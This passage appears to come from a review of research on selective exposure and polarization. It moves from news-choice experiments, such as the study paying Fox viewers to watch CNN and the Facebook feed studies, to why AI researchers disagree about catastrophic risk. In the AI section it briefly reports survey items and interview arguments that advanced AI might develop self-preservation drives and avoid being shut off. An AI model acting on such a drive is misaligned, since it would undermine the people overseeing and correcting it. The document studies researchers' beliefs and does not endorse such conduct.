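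Students chose a mixture more often when it was more useful, but still not often enough. In some rounds, the computer reported the average of the three visible numbers as the student's estimate, which made one-sided samples very costly. A mixture was then worth about 75 prize points and cost at most 20, but at the highest prices students chose one only about 35% of the time.

Many people wanted both sides in Calford and Chakraborty's experiment, whereas many of Charness and colleagues' participants wanted only their own. Calford and Chakraborty's students had no hypothesis to confirm, and they could take a mixture instead of choosing between two sources. They also had to report a number, and a forecaster scored on squared error has more to gain from reading both sides than someone choosing between two actions. Any of these features could explain the difference, because the experiment did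 not vary them separately.

### Choices that touch on politics or self-interest

In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) tested whether people will give up accuracy for agreement. They offered American voters a free weekly newsletter of the top economic policy articles from the *Boston Herald*, a newspaper most participants did not know well.

The researchers first described a report by the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of proposed laws. The report found that a Democratic bill for a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The *Herald* had published one article that mentioned only the lost jobs and another that mentioned both figures. About 2,700 people who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020 each learned about one of these articles, chosen at random. Another 2,300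 took part in a second experiment about a Republican health plan. Its one-sided article mentioned that 20 million more people would be uninsured but not that the deficit would fall. Everyone then decided whether to sign up for the newsletter.

The table compares people who learned about a one-sided article with those who learned about a balanced one. Perceived accuracy is in standard deviations.

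| Voters | Slant of the article | Change in perceived accuracy | Sign-ups after a balanced article | Change in sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden | Left | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 points (not significant) |
| Trump | Right | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 points (not significant) |
| Trump | Left | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 points |

Chopra and colleagues conclude that voters trade accuracy against agreement. People who wanted only accuracy should have been put off by any slant they noticed, but not every slant had that effect. Slant toward their own side didn't attract more of them either, as it should have if they wanted only agreement.

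Trump voters' reaction to the right-leaning article is weak evidence for this, because they hardly thought it less accurate. They could have been judging its accuracy by whether they agreed with it, as Clara did, and choosing on accuracy alone. Biden voters in the health plan experiment give better evidence. The left-leaning article made them think the newsletter was much less accurate, but nearly as many of them signed up.

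Chopra and colleagues estimate how much accuracy and agreement each matter to people by comparing changes in their opinions of the newsletter with changes in sign-ups. For Biden voters, a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived accuracy adds 0.20 to a score for the newsletter's attractiveness, and the same rise in agreement adds 0.37. The left-leaning article lowered the score by 0.15 through accuracy and raised it by 0.11 through agreement, so the two effects nearly cancelled. The right-leaning article lowered it by 0.18 through accuracy and 0.32 through agreement, or 0.50 in total. Across all voters, accuracy had 41% of the weight and agreement 59%, but the margin of error is wide enough that the two could be equal. Biden voters without a college degree appeared to care almost entirely about agreement.

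A reader who wants a newspaper to make the same judgments she would, as in Suen's argument, might also tolerate slant toward her side. When Chopra and colleagues asked people why the *Herald* had mentioned only one figure, 54% of those who had learned about a one-sided article mentioned political bias. Very few mentioned anything like delegating their judgment to the newspaper, although people can't always explain why they choose as they do. The newsletter was free and little depended on reading it, so agreement may matter less when a mistake would hurt the reader.

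Self-interest can affect the choice of source in another way. Innocenti and Rohde (2025), in *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*, ran an experiment on a panel drawn at random from the German population. Participants were placed in groups of four, and each received 10 units that they could keep or put into a common fund. The fund's return was either high enough that the group gained from contributions or so low that it lost from them. In both cases, each person earned most by contributing nothing.

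Some participants could first consult one of two sources for free. One usually reported a low return but sometimes proved that the return was high, and the other usually reported a high return but sometimes proved that it was low. The experimenters then told everyone the correct updated probability, so nobody could misinterpret a report.

Of the people who had this choice, 87% consulted a source, and 65% of those chose the one that usually reported a low return. Che and Mierendorff's model implies that the choice may depend on a person's prior, but Innocenti and Rohde found no significant difference between people with different priors. This is the second experiment in which the prior had less influence than it should have.

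People whom Innocenti and Rohde classified as selfish were less likely to consult a source. Those who did were more likely than others to choose the one that usually reported a high return. Only that source could prove the return was low, which would show that contributing nothing was best for the group too. More generous people tended to choose the source that could prove that contributing was worthwhile. Innocenti and Rohde suggest that both kinds of people wanted to be certain that what they wanted to do was right. They classified people partly by what they did after seeing the information, which could distort the comparison, but people's reported willingness to contribute to environmental protection gave a similar result.

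Participants who could consult a source contributed less on average than those who could not, partly because most of them received a report that the return was low and lowered their estimates. Sources that lean to one side do not generally cause such a drop, because they cannot shift beliefs on average when people update correctly.

People can also ask different questions without looking for an excuse. In Novák and colleagues' theory of the status quo, they do so only because they have different things to give up. The team's laboratory test partly supported the theory.

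### Calculation, rule of thumb or taste

A like-minded choice can therefore come from a correct calculation, a mistaken rule of thumb or a taste for agreement, and a single choice seldom shows which. In rounds where false reports were possible, Charness and colleagues' participants were right to choose the like-minded adviser, even though it looked like confirmation bias. But about half of those who did so consistently were following a rule that happened to fit those rounds, and the same rule led them wrong when reports could be missing. Similarly, the people who chose a better-informed red expert when six balls were blue were right, but most would have made the same choice with eight blue balls.

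| Explanation | What happens if the opposing source becomes more useful? | Does it apply to ball colors? | How common is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | The person switches to it | Yes | About 25% of Charness and colleagues' participants |
| Mistaken rule of seeking confirmation | She stays with the like-minded source | Yes | About 25% of the same participants |
| Taste for agreement | She switches only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the lost agreement | No | About half the weight in US voters' newsletter choices |

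In the last column, the 25% figures are shares of people, while the weight for taste describes an average voter who cares about both accuracy and agreement. The figures also come from different tasks, so they don't show that taste is twice as common as the rule.

Researchers can separate calculation from the other two explanations only by watching the same person both when the like-minded source is better and when the opposing source is. They can separate the rule from taste only by using a question the person doesn't care about, where the rule still applies but taste does not. The newsletter experiment could not separate rule from taste, because someone who believes that sources on her own side are the most useful would also have tolerated slant toward her side. Part of what Chopra and colleagues attribute to a taste for agreement may therefore come from the mistaken rule. Charness and colleagues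 propose teaching people to reason about sources as a next step. This might show how much comes from the rule, because the training should change the behavior of people who follow a mistaken rule more than that of people who enjoy agreement.

Whether people choose the better adviser or seek confirmation also affects how far apart they end up. Suppose that A gives green a probability of 0.7 and B gives it 0.3. Each consults one adviser, who may report nothing, and both understand what silence implies. If both correctly choose the better adviser and hear nothing, A moves to 0.84 and B to 0.16, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.69. If both mistakenly seek confirmation and hear nothing, A's adviser has failed to reveal a green ball and B's has failed to reveal an orange one, so both should move to 0.5, which closes the gap.

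Therefore, neither split opinions nor like-minded reading shows whether people chose their sources well. The second condition for rational selective exposure, that each choice of source leaves the reader better off, has to be checked for the particular sources and decision. For a researcher who reads mainly her own camp's work on AI risk, that means finding out which camp's sources are more likely to show that she is wrong, if she is.

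## Whether changing what people read changes what they believe

To show that rational selective exposure caused a split, researchers must show that what people find moves their opinions apart, and that sharing what they found closes the part of the gap that selection opened. Laboratory experiments in which people choose between advisers can't show either. The evidence has to come from studies of the news people actually follow, and most of these concern American voters.

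### How separate people's news sources are

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, borrowed the isolation index from research on racial segregation. For each outlet, they calculated the conservative share of its audience, leaving out moderates. A person's conservative exposure is the average of that share across the outlets she uses. The index is the average exposure of conservatives minus the average exposure of liberals. It is zero if both groups use the same outlets equally and 100 points if they have none in common.

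On news websites in 2009, the average conservative's exposure was 60.6% and the average liberal's was 53.1%, for an index of 7.5. That is a larger difference in reading than it sounds. Suppose there are two newspapers and two camps of equal size, and each camp makes 60% of its visits to its own paper. One paper's audience is then 60% conservative and the other's is 40%. Conservatives have an exposure of 52% and liberals 48%, so the index is only 4. In general, if each camp makes a share *x* of its visits to its own outlet, the index is (2*x* − 1)². The last column of the table uses this formula to give the split of visits that would produce each index.

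| Setting | Isolation index | Share of visits to one's own side that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 | 57% |
| Cable television news | 3.3 | 59% |
| News websites | 7.5 | 64% |
| National newspapers | 10.4 | 66% |
| Workplaces | 16.8 | 70% |
| Families | 24.3 | 75% |
| People one trusts | 30.3 | 78% |

By this measure, people were much less separated by politics in the news they read than among the people they spent time with. Very one-sided news diets were also rare. Someone who read only the *New York Times* website had a more liberal news diet than 95% of people who got news online. Visitors to the most conservative sites, such as Rush Limbaugh's, were more likely than the typical online reader to have visited the *Times*, so unlike A and B, they did not consult only their own side.

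But the index treats two people who visit the same site as if they saw the same news. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked indirectly whether this matters by looking at two days when a single story dominated the news, and found that the index was no higher than usual. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rate the slant of nearly every hard-news article that the top 100 American outlets published online in 2019, then compared what Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook. They call the difference in slant "arguably high," and find that much of it comes from people choosing articles that suit their views within the same outlet, as the Finnish Twitter users did with climate news.

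Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured everything that American adults saw in their Facebook feeds in the summer of 2020. They defined a like-minded source as a friend, page or group that shares the user's politics, whatever it posts. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

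Television audiences may be more politically separate than the 2010 index suggests. That index relied on what people said they watched. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) instead linked viewing records to surveys and administrative data. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science website, about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and relatively few of those who share their channel's politics also watch channels from the other side. Broockman and Kalla argue that people can get into the habit of watching a partisan channel for its nonpolitical attractions, even if they do not fully share its slant. Any effect on these viewers' beliefs would not be rational selective exposure, because they did not choose the channel to help them make decisions.

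### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Broockman and Kalla had already tested what happens when partisan viewers change channel, as they describe in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN or MSNBC. They asked people in these households whether they would watch CNN for pay, and randomly selected some of those who agreed. For four weeks in September 2020, those selected earned $15 for each hour of CNN and took quizzes to show they had watched. On average, they got 12.4 of 15 questions right.

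According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 viewers switched to CNN, watching it for an average of 5.8 hours a week, and 459 did not switch. The participants were likely to be hard to persuade. They reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2022).

That month, CNN gave more time to Covid-19 and election integrity, and Fox to race and protests. The viewers who switched learned what CNN reported and missed what Fox reported. They were less likely than the others to believe that Donald Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against Covid at its rallies, and less likely to agree that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail-in ballots. They also considered Covid more important relative to the harm done by protests. Their rating of Trump on a "feeling thermometer,"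 which usually runs from 0 to 100, fell by 3 points, but their votes did not change.

Leaving out facts, as the newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model do, therefore affects what real audiences believe. In the experiment, viewers who had switched were also 0.20 standard deviations more inclined to doubt that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. Some of them had probably underestimated how much Fox left out, a mistake like the one that makes opinions diverge in the model of Bowen and colleagues.

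The experiment is less informative about how much of the gap between the two audiences comes from their news, because estimating that also requires knowing CNN viewers' opinions. For example, if Fox viewers rated Trump at 85 and CNN viewers at 15, a 3-point fall in the Fox viewers' rating would remove about 4% of the gap. The participants had also agreed beforehand to watch CNN for money, and people who would refuse might react differently.

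### Changing what Facebook shows

In a large experiment described in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) offered randomly chosen Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets, without paying them to read anything. The offers changed the slant of the news sites people visited. Those who saw news from the other side became less negative about the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that an outlet's leaning affected their political opinions.

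He also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from an opposing outlet, even after they had subscribed to it. In an example from the American Economic Association's summary, a liberal who subscribes to MSNBC's page sees more of its posts than a liberal who subscribes to Fox News's page sees of Fox's. Feeds are therefore one-sided partly because of what the platform chooses to show, and someone looking only at what a person reads could easily confuse the platform's choices with the reader's.

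From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Nyhan and colleagues had Facebook rank posts from like-minded sources lower for about half of 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. Meta, Facebook's owner, worked on the study but could not block its results. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the others. After the election, the two groups did not differ measurably on any of eight outcomes, including feelings about the parties, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. The data rule out any effect as large as 0.12 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

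The treatment changed users' feeds much more than it changed the political evidence they saw. Treated users typically saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources instead of 143, and about 71 from the other side instead of 55. Only about 7% of the posts the median Facebook user saw were political. At that rate, the treatment would have removed three or four like-minded political posts a day and added about one opposing post. The participants saw more like-minded political content than most users, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher, but still small compared with an hour of CNN. Treated users were also more likely to click on or share the like-minded posts they saw.

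### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, ran a longer experiment in Türkiye, where the state influences much of the press. Over seven months, they exposed people to online outlets from the other political side. Participants used the assigned outlets more, whichever side the outlets came from, and there is evidence that their political views became more moderate. This is a larger change than Levy found, but the countries also differ, so we can't attribute it to the extra months alone.

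Chatbots let researchers control almost everything a person hears in a conversation. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue with GPT-4.1. The researchers gave it a party and a position, so that it sometimes belonged to the participant's party but disagreed with her, and sometimes belonged to the other party but agreed with her. The paper's main claim is that breaking expectations in this way reduces polarization. The study measured feelings about the other party separately from participants' own positions on the issue.

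But a chatbot from the other party that agrees with the participant gives her no argument against her view. If she becomes friendlier, it is because she has learned something about the other party, or thinks she has. A single conversation is also a poor substitute for years of different reading, so a result of this kind is better evidence of how people react to a speaker's identity than of how that reading would affect them.

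### Facts, opinions and feelings

The experiments seem to contradict each other until one separates the outcomes.

| Experiment | Factual beliefs | Political opinions | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox viewers paid to watch CNN | Changed, in the direction of CNN's coverage | Moderated on topics CNN covered; votes unchanged | Trump's rating fell 3 points; no change toward CNN |
| Facebook subscriptions (Levy) | Not among the main findings | No evidence of change | Less negative toward the other party |
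| Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook (Nyhan and colleagues) | No measurable change | No measurable change | No measurable change |

The entry on moderated opinions comes from PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, which summarizes the 2025 published version of Broockman and Kalla's CNN experiment.

If beliefs follow evidence, a new source should change factual beliefs more than other beliefs, and only on the subjects it covers. This is what happened in the CNN experiment. The result also counts against the theory that people explain away unwelcome news and become more extreme. Broockman and Kalla had thought, based on research on selective exposure, that their viewers might resist CNN completely.

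Opinions should move less, since they depend on what people value as well as on what they think is true. A viewer can learn that a rally was unsafe and still want the same president. Feelings about the other party are harder to classify, because they may rest partly on beliefs about what its members are like. Reading their newspapers is one way to learn about them, which would explain Levy's result without any change in policy views. The Facebook study also fits the idea that people respond to evidence, because it supplied so little evidence, but it would fit equally well if people ignored what they read.

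None of these experiments shows how different people interpret the same news. Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that their own measure has a similar limit, since liberals and conservatives may interpret similar content differently.

### Weeks of change and years of difference

Suppose a viewer has watched 14 hours of Fox a week for ten years, or about 7,300 hours, and that this has raised her probability for some claim from 50% to 95%. In the CNN experiment, the average participant watched about 23 hours of CNN. If every hour counted equally, those 23 hours would lower her probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The real effect should be larger, because much of her Fox viewing repeated what she had already heard. But a month of different news will still change her beliefs about that month's events far more than it changes a view she has built up over a decade. We should therefore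 expect a small effect on long-held opinions even if the news produced them.

This reasoning assumes that people keep what they learn. Broockman told The College Fix, a conservative news site about American universities, that participants went back to their old viewing habits and beliefs once the payments stopped. They may have forgotten what CNN told them, or Fox may have outweighed it. If beliefs mostly reflect the last few weeks of news, then a month-long experiment captures most of the effect that years of exposure would have. A long experiment with repeated surveys could test this, since the effect should keep growing if evidence accumulates and level off early if people forget.

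Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture effects that build up over years, although they found no difference in effect between recent and long-standing Facebook users. They also note that, for ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content but did not increase it, and that increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them.

Evidence over longer periods casts doubt on the internet as the main cause of polarization. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, combined eight measures of polarization among American adults and found that it had grown most in the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. Television could still be a cause, and Hosseinmardi (2022) complains that most studies of echo chambers had left it out.

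### How researchers differ from voters

Researchers who disagree about AI risk differ from these voters in ways that could make changed reading matter either more or less.

A researcher may spend hours a day reading papers about her question, while political news is a small part of what a Facebook user sees. A month of reading the other camp would therefore give her far more evidence than any of these experiments gave a voter. She can also check a paper's data, whereas a Fox viewer had no easy way to notice what Fox had left out. Unlike a voter, she has something to gain from being right, because her beliefs determine what she works on.

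But the largest changes in these experiments were in beliefs about recent events, such as precautions at a rally. The podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and a probability of catastrophe by 2100 depends mostly on those. If the two camps generally disagree in the same way, reading each other's work would correct few facts and might barely narrow the gap, even if different reading had helped to create it.

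It is also harder to measure how separate the researchers are. Gentzkow and Shapiro could ask people whether they were liberal or conservative and record which sites they visited. For AI researchers, one would need to know each person's view and everything she reads or hears, including drafts and conversations with colleagues. Citations are an incomplete substitute, because people cite work they have only skimmed and read much that they never cite.

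## What AI researchers know of each other's arguments

Besides looking at citations, one can check whether the concerned and skeptical camps draw on different sources by asking researchers which of the other side's ideas they know, or by seeing whom they write papers with.

### Which ideas each group knows

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The public estimates Field cites range from below 1% (LeCun) to 99% (Yampolskiy).

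Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. Most of them had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The published percentages are consistent with a group of only about eight safety researchers, and seven of them seem to have rated every statement. Field warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

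Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table leaves out the broad term "machine learning algorithms," which everyone knew.

| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
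| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same subgoals, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% |
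| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many uncertain quantities depend on their neighbors | 41% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, and about 16% more knew a little about it.

The participants who worried least about catastrophic risk were the least familiar with the safety concepts. The safety researchers were less familiar than the others with some machine-learning concepts, especially Markov random fields. We would expect this pattern if each group mainly read its own literature.

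But people can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% did not know what instrumental convergence meant, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same claim. Many participants also did not know specialized terms from machine learning itself, so some of the gap may only be that people do not know the vocabulary of other subfields.

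The link between familiarity and concern is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The link looks stronger for scalable oversight. Of those who knew the concept well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," compared with 41% of the others. The seven safety researchers probably account for part of this gap, because their average answer was so low that none of them can have agreed. If all seven knew the concept well, then a little over 20% of the others who knew it well agreed, or three or four people.

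Field's groups also do not match the concerned and skeptical camps exactly, because the survey asked whether people agreed with statements, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both, and their answers would be hard to assign to either camp.

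### Whom they write papers with

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They define safety as work on keeping advanced systems under control, and ethics as work on present harms such as bias and discrimination. They labeled each author by the keywords in his or her papers, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

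In the study, 83.1% of co-authorships joined people with the same label. The figure was 73.5% among safety researchers and 68.2% among ethics researchers. All three figures are higher than random labeling would produce.

Other figures in the study make the two fields look less separate. By its own keyword count, 51% of the authors in the network had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also trace chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers are connected, 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, and 16.9% of pairs with one of each. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be connected within five steps to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. If the labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of the mixed pairs would be connected, so there is some separation, but it is no longer statistically significant at seven steps.

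Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results give a similar figure, 88.1%, but for the 5% of authors with the most co-authors. With field labels assigned at random, the same authors would still account for 86.4%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the link between the two communities is unusually fragile. It mainly reflects a pattern found in most scientific fields, where a few prolific people link many others.

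Even a much larger separation would not show that the concerned and skeptical camps read different things. People can read work by authors they have never written with, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship does not capture this kind of influence. The division between safety and ethics also differs from the division between the concerned and the skeptical. Someone who studies how to stop users from misusing chatbots counts as a safety researcher, whatever she thinks about extinction, and a skeptic who works on neither subject is not included.

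Much of the argument about catastrophic risk happens outside conference papers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted because many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and shared offices. Some of the 17 thought their own movement was too insular. An outsider who read only the published papers would miss these conversations, along with the podcasts and newsletters that cover the subject.

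An informal test suggests that little of this talk had reached the rest of the field by the end of 2024. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking 38 people at that year's NeurIPS conference what "AGI" stands for. Only 63% could say that it meant artificial general intelligence. The test was small, and the figure is probably higher now that AI has become much bigger news.

### Whether hearing the arguments changes minds

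Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. If so, showing people the arguments should make them more concerned.

The survey included a small test of this. Each participant rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. The first was by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why AI systems might escape human control. The second was a vivid near-term scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the third was an older warning by Bill Joy about technology in general. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

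After reading, participants were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Field suggests that participants may have been defensive or found it hard to revise their views. It may also have been reasonable for them not to change their views much after five minutes of reading, particularly if they had seen the argument before.

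Longer conversations seem to have done more. In early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. The invitation emails did not mention AI safety. Few people replied, and Gates thinks this biased the sample toward friendly people. Eleven of the interviews are available in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*.

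Gates put two arguments to the researchers. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, which is instrumental convergence, though Gates did not use the term. For each argument, 55 of the 97 said at some point that it was valid.

Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment before. Of those who had not, just over half (30 people) accepted the first argument once they heard it, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who had. Prior familiarity therefore made some difference, but not much. The researchers who rejected the argument had heard it explained and could ask questions, so ignorance of it does not explain their view. Common objections were that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work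 and that testing would catch faults before release. These are forecasts and causal beliefs, like those that divided the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied.

Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a large response to an hour's conversation, but the survey had no comparison group, and the question did not cover which way their beliefs had moved. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Those effects may have included new respect for the argument as well as better reasons for rejecting it.

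Unfamiliarity with the arguments is therefore a plausible cause of low concern among some researchers, probably a minority. It does not explain why they were unfamiliar.

### When the other side's literature is worth a week

A researcher who thinks catastrophe very unlikely may have correctly decided that reading about it is a poor use of her time. Her low concern would then cause her unfamiliarity with the arguments. Such a decision is reasonable when the expected value of the information is lower than that of other uses of her time.

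Suppose a machine-learning researcher is choosing a project for the next two years, or about 100 working weeks. Let S be the claim that working on AI safety would be a better use of that time than her present project. All the inputs are assumptions made for the example:

- Her present project is worth 100 units, one for each week of work.
- Two years on safety are worth 200 units if S is true and 50 if it is false. She should therefore switch only if she thinks S is more than one-third likely.
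- A week with the safety literature costs her one unit. It gives her convincing evidence for S half the time if S is true, and 5% of the time if it is false.

If she starts at 10%, she expects a 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 chance of being rightly convinced, which gains her 100 units, and a 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 chance of being wrongly convinced, which loses her 50. The reading is worth 5 − 2.25 = 2.75 units on average, which easily justifies the week.

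| Probability of S before reading | After convincing evidence | Value of the reading, in weeks | Worth a week? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 0 | No |
| 5% | 34% | 0.125 | No |
| 10% | 53% | 2.75 | Yes |
| 20% | 71% | 8 | Yes |

At 5%, the reading is worth about five hours of her time. At 2%, it is worth nothing, because even convincing evidence would leave her below one-third and she would stay where she is. The break-even point is just under 7%.

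A safety researcher can make the same calculation for the skeptics' literature. Suppose it gives her convincing evidence against S half the time if S is false and 5% of the time if S is true. She should spend a week reading it only if she thinks S is less than about 78% likely. With these inputs, people who put S below 7% or above 78% are right to ignore the other side's literature, and anyone in between should spend a week reading it.

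The answer also depends on how much she trusts the literature. If she thinks it would seem convincing 20% of the time even if S were false, finding it convincing would raise her credence in S from 10% to only 22%, and reading it would be worth nothing to her. One of Field's participants complained that the assigned passage was "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A reader who expects the rest of the literature to be like that has a sound reason to skip it, even if she is wrong about its quality.

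Whether she could change projects at all matters just as much. Gates recorded 55 interviewees' answers on whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of those 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or an incentive. Many who were not interested said they had other priorities or skills. If nothing she read would make her switch, a week of reading has no value for this decision, whatever her prior.

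A researcher whose estimate is 2% would be right not to read if only her own project mattered, even though convincing evidence would have raised her estimate eightfold. Reader A likewise had no reason to read a second source before publishing her belief. If other people rely on the researcher's estimate and it is wrong, most of the harm falls on them, so she has less reason to read than they would like.

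The calculation can explain why people with strong views stay unfamiliar with the other side, but it takes their priors as given, so it can't explain why a researcher started at 2%.

### Training, careers and money

Training is one possible explanation, because it can determine both what a person reads and what she believes. A doctoral student in computer vision reads computer-vision papers because her work requires it, and she may also pick up her supervisor's opinion of AI risk. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety, where people are likely to arrive already concerned and then learn the vocabulary. The two groups could therefore differ in what they read and believe without either having avoided the other's arguments.

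Employment can work in the same way. A researcher at an AI company may find it awkward to conclude that its products could be catastrophic, as may one with grants from funders worried about extinction to conclude that AI poses no such risk. In Field's survey, average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. This pattern could arise because people come to believe what suits their employer, but it is equally consistent with people choosing jobs that match their beliefs.

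Two other results count somewhat against a strong effect of working for a company. Industry staff agreed least of the three groups that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86 against 2.14 for safety researchers and 2.29 for academics, though only about 14 people in industry answered. Academics were only slightly more likely than industry researchers to accept both of the arguments Gates presented, a difference well within the margin of error.

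Roytburg and Miller blame the divide between safety and ethics partly on separate conferences, funding streams and university departments, and they think researchers who cross it face heavy social and professional penalties. They did not measure funding or careers, so this is their interpretation of the network they studied. They also describe a common argument among ethics researchers that attention to existential risk takes talent and money away from people whom AI is already harming. Groups that compete for the same funds have a reason to dispute each other's claims as well as to ignore them.

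Friendship and reputation probably matter too. Field notes that online debate about existential risk has become tribal, with each side using labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" for the other. Safety researchers share ideas mainly through conversation, so choosing friends also means choosing sources. In Hyland and Albarracin's model, social rewards such as friendship and reputation can split people even when they have seen the same evidence.

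A researcher who reads only her own camp's work to keep her job, grant or friends may be acting in her own interest, but this is not rational selective exposure, because she would gain from fitting in even if the reading taught her nothing.

Following the same researchers for several years, especially those who change jobs, would help to separate these causes. If a researcher becomes more concerned before she starts reading about safety, her concern is driving the reading. If she reads first, the reading may be driving her concern. If both change only after she joins a safety team, her new colleagues or employer are the more likely cause. Paying a random subset of researchers to spend a week reading the other side's literature would be a cleaner test of what reading does, because the payment would compensate them for time they would otherwise not think worth spending. Forecasting tournaments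 have come closest to such an experiment.

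## Putting both AI-risk camps before the same evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people who disagree about AI risk to debate it at length. If selective reading had caused most of their disagreement, sharing evidence should have removed most of it, but in both projects their views hardly moved closer. This is evidence against selective exposure as the main cause, though its strength depends on who took part and how much evidence they actually exchanged.

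### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of very accurate short-term forecasts in past tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and similar subjects. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, partly in teams, and wrote explanations to improve each other's forecasts.

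Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, the institute mostly offered participants money for accurate forecasts of nearer events, arguments that persuaded others, and correct guesses about what other participants would say.

| AI-caused event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
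| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters', and discussion did little to change that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

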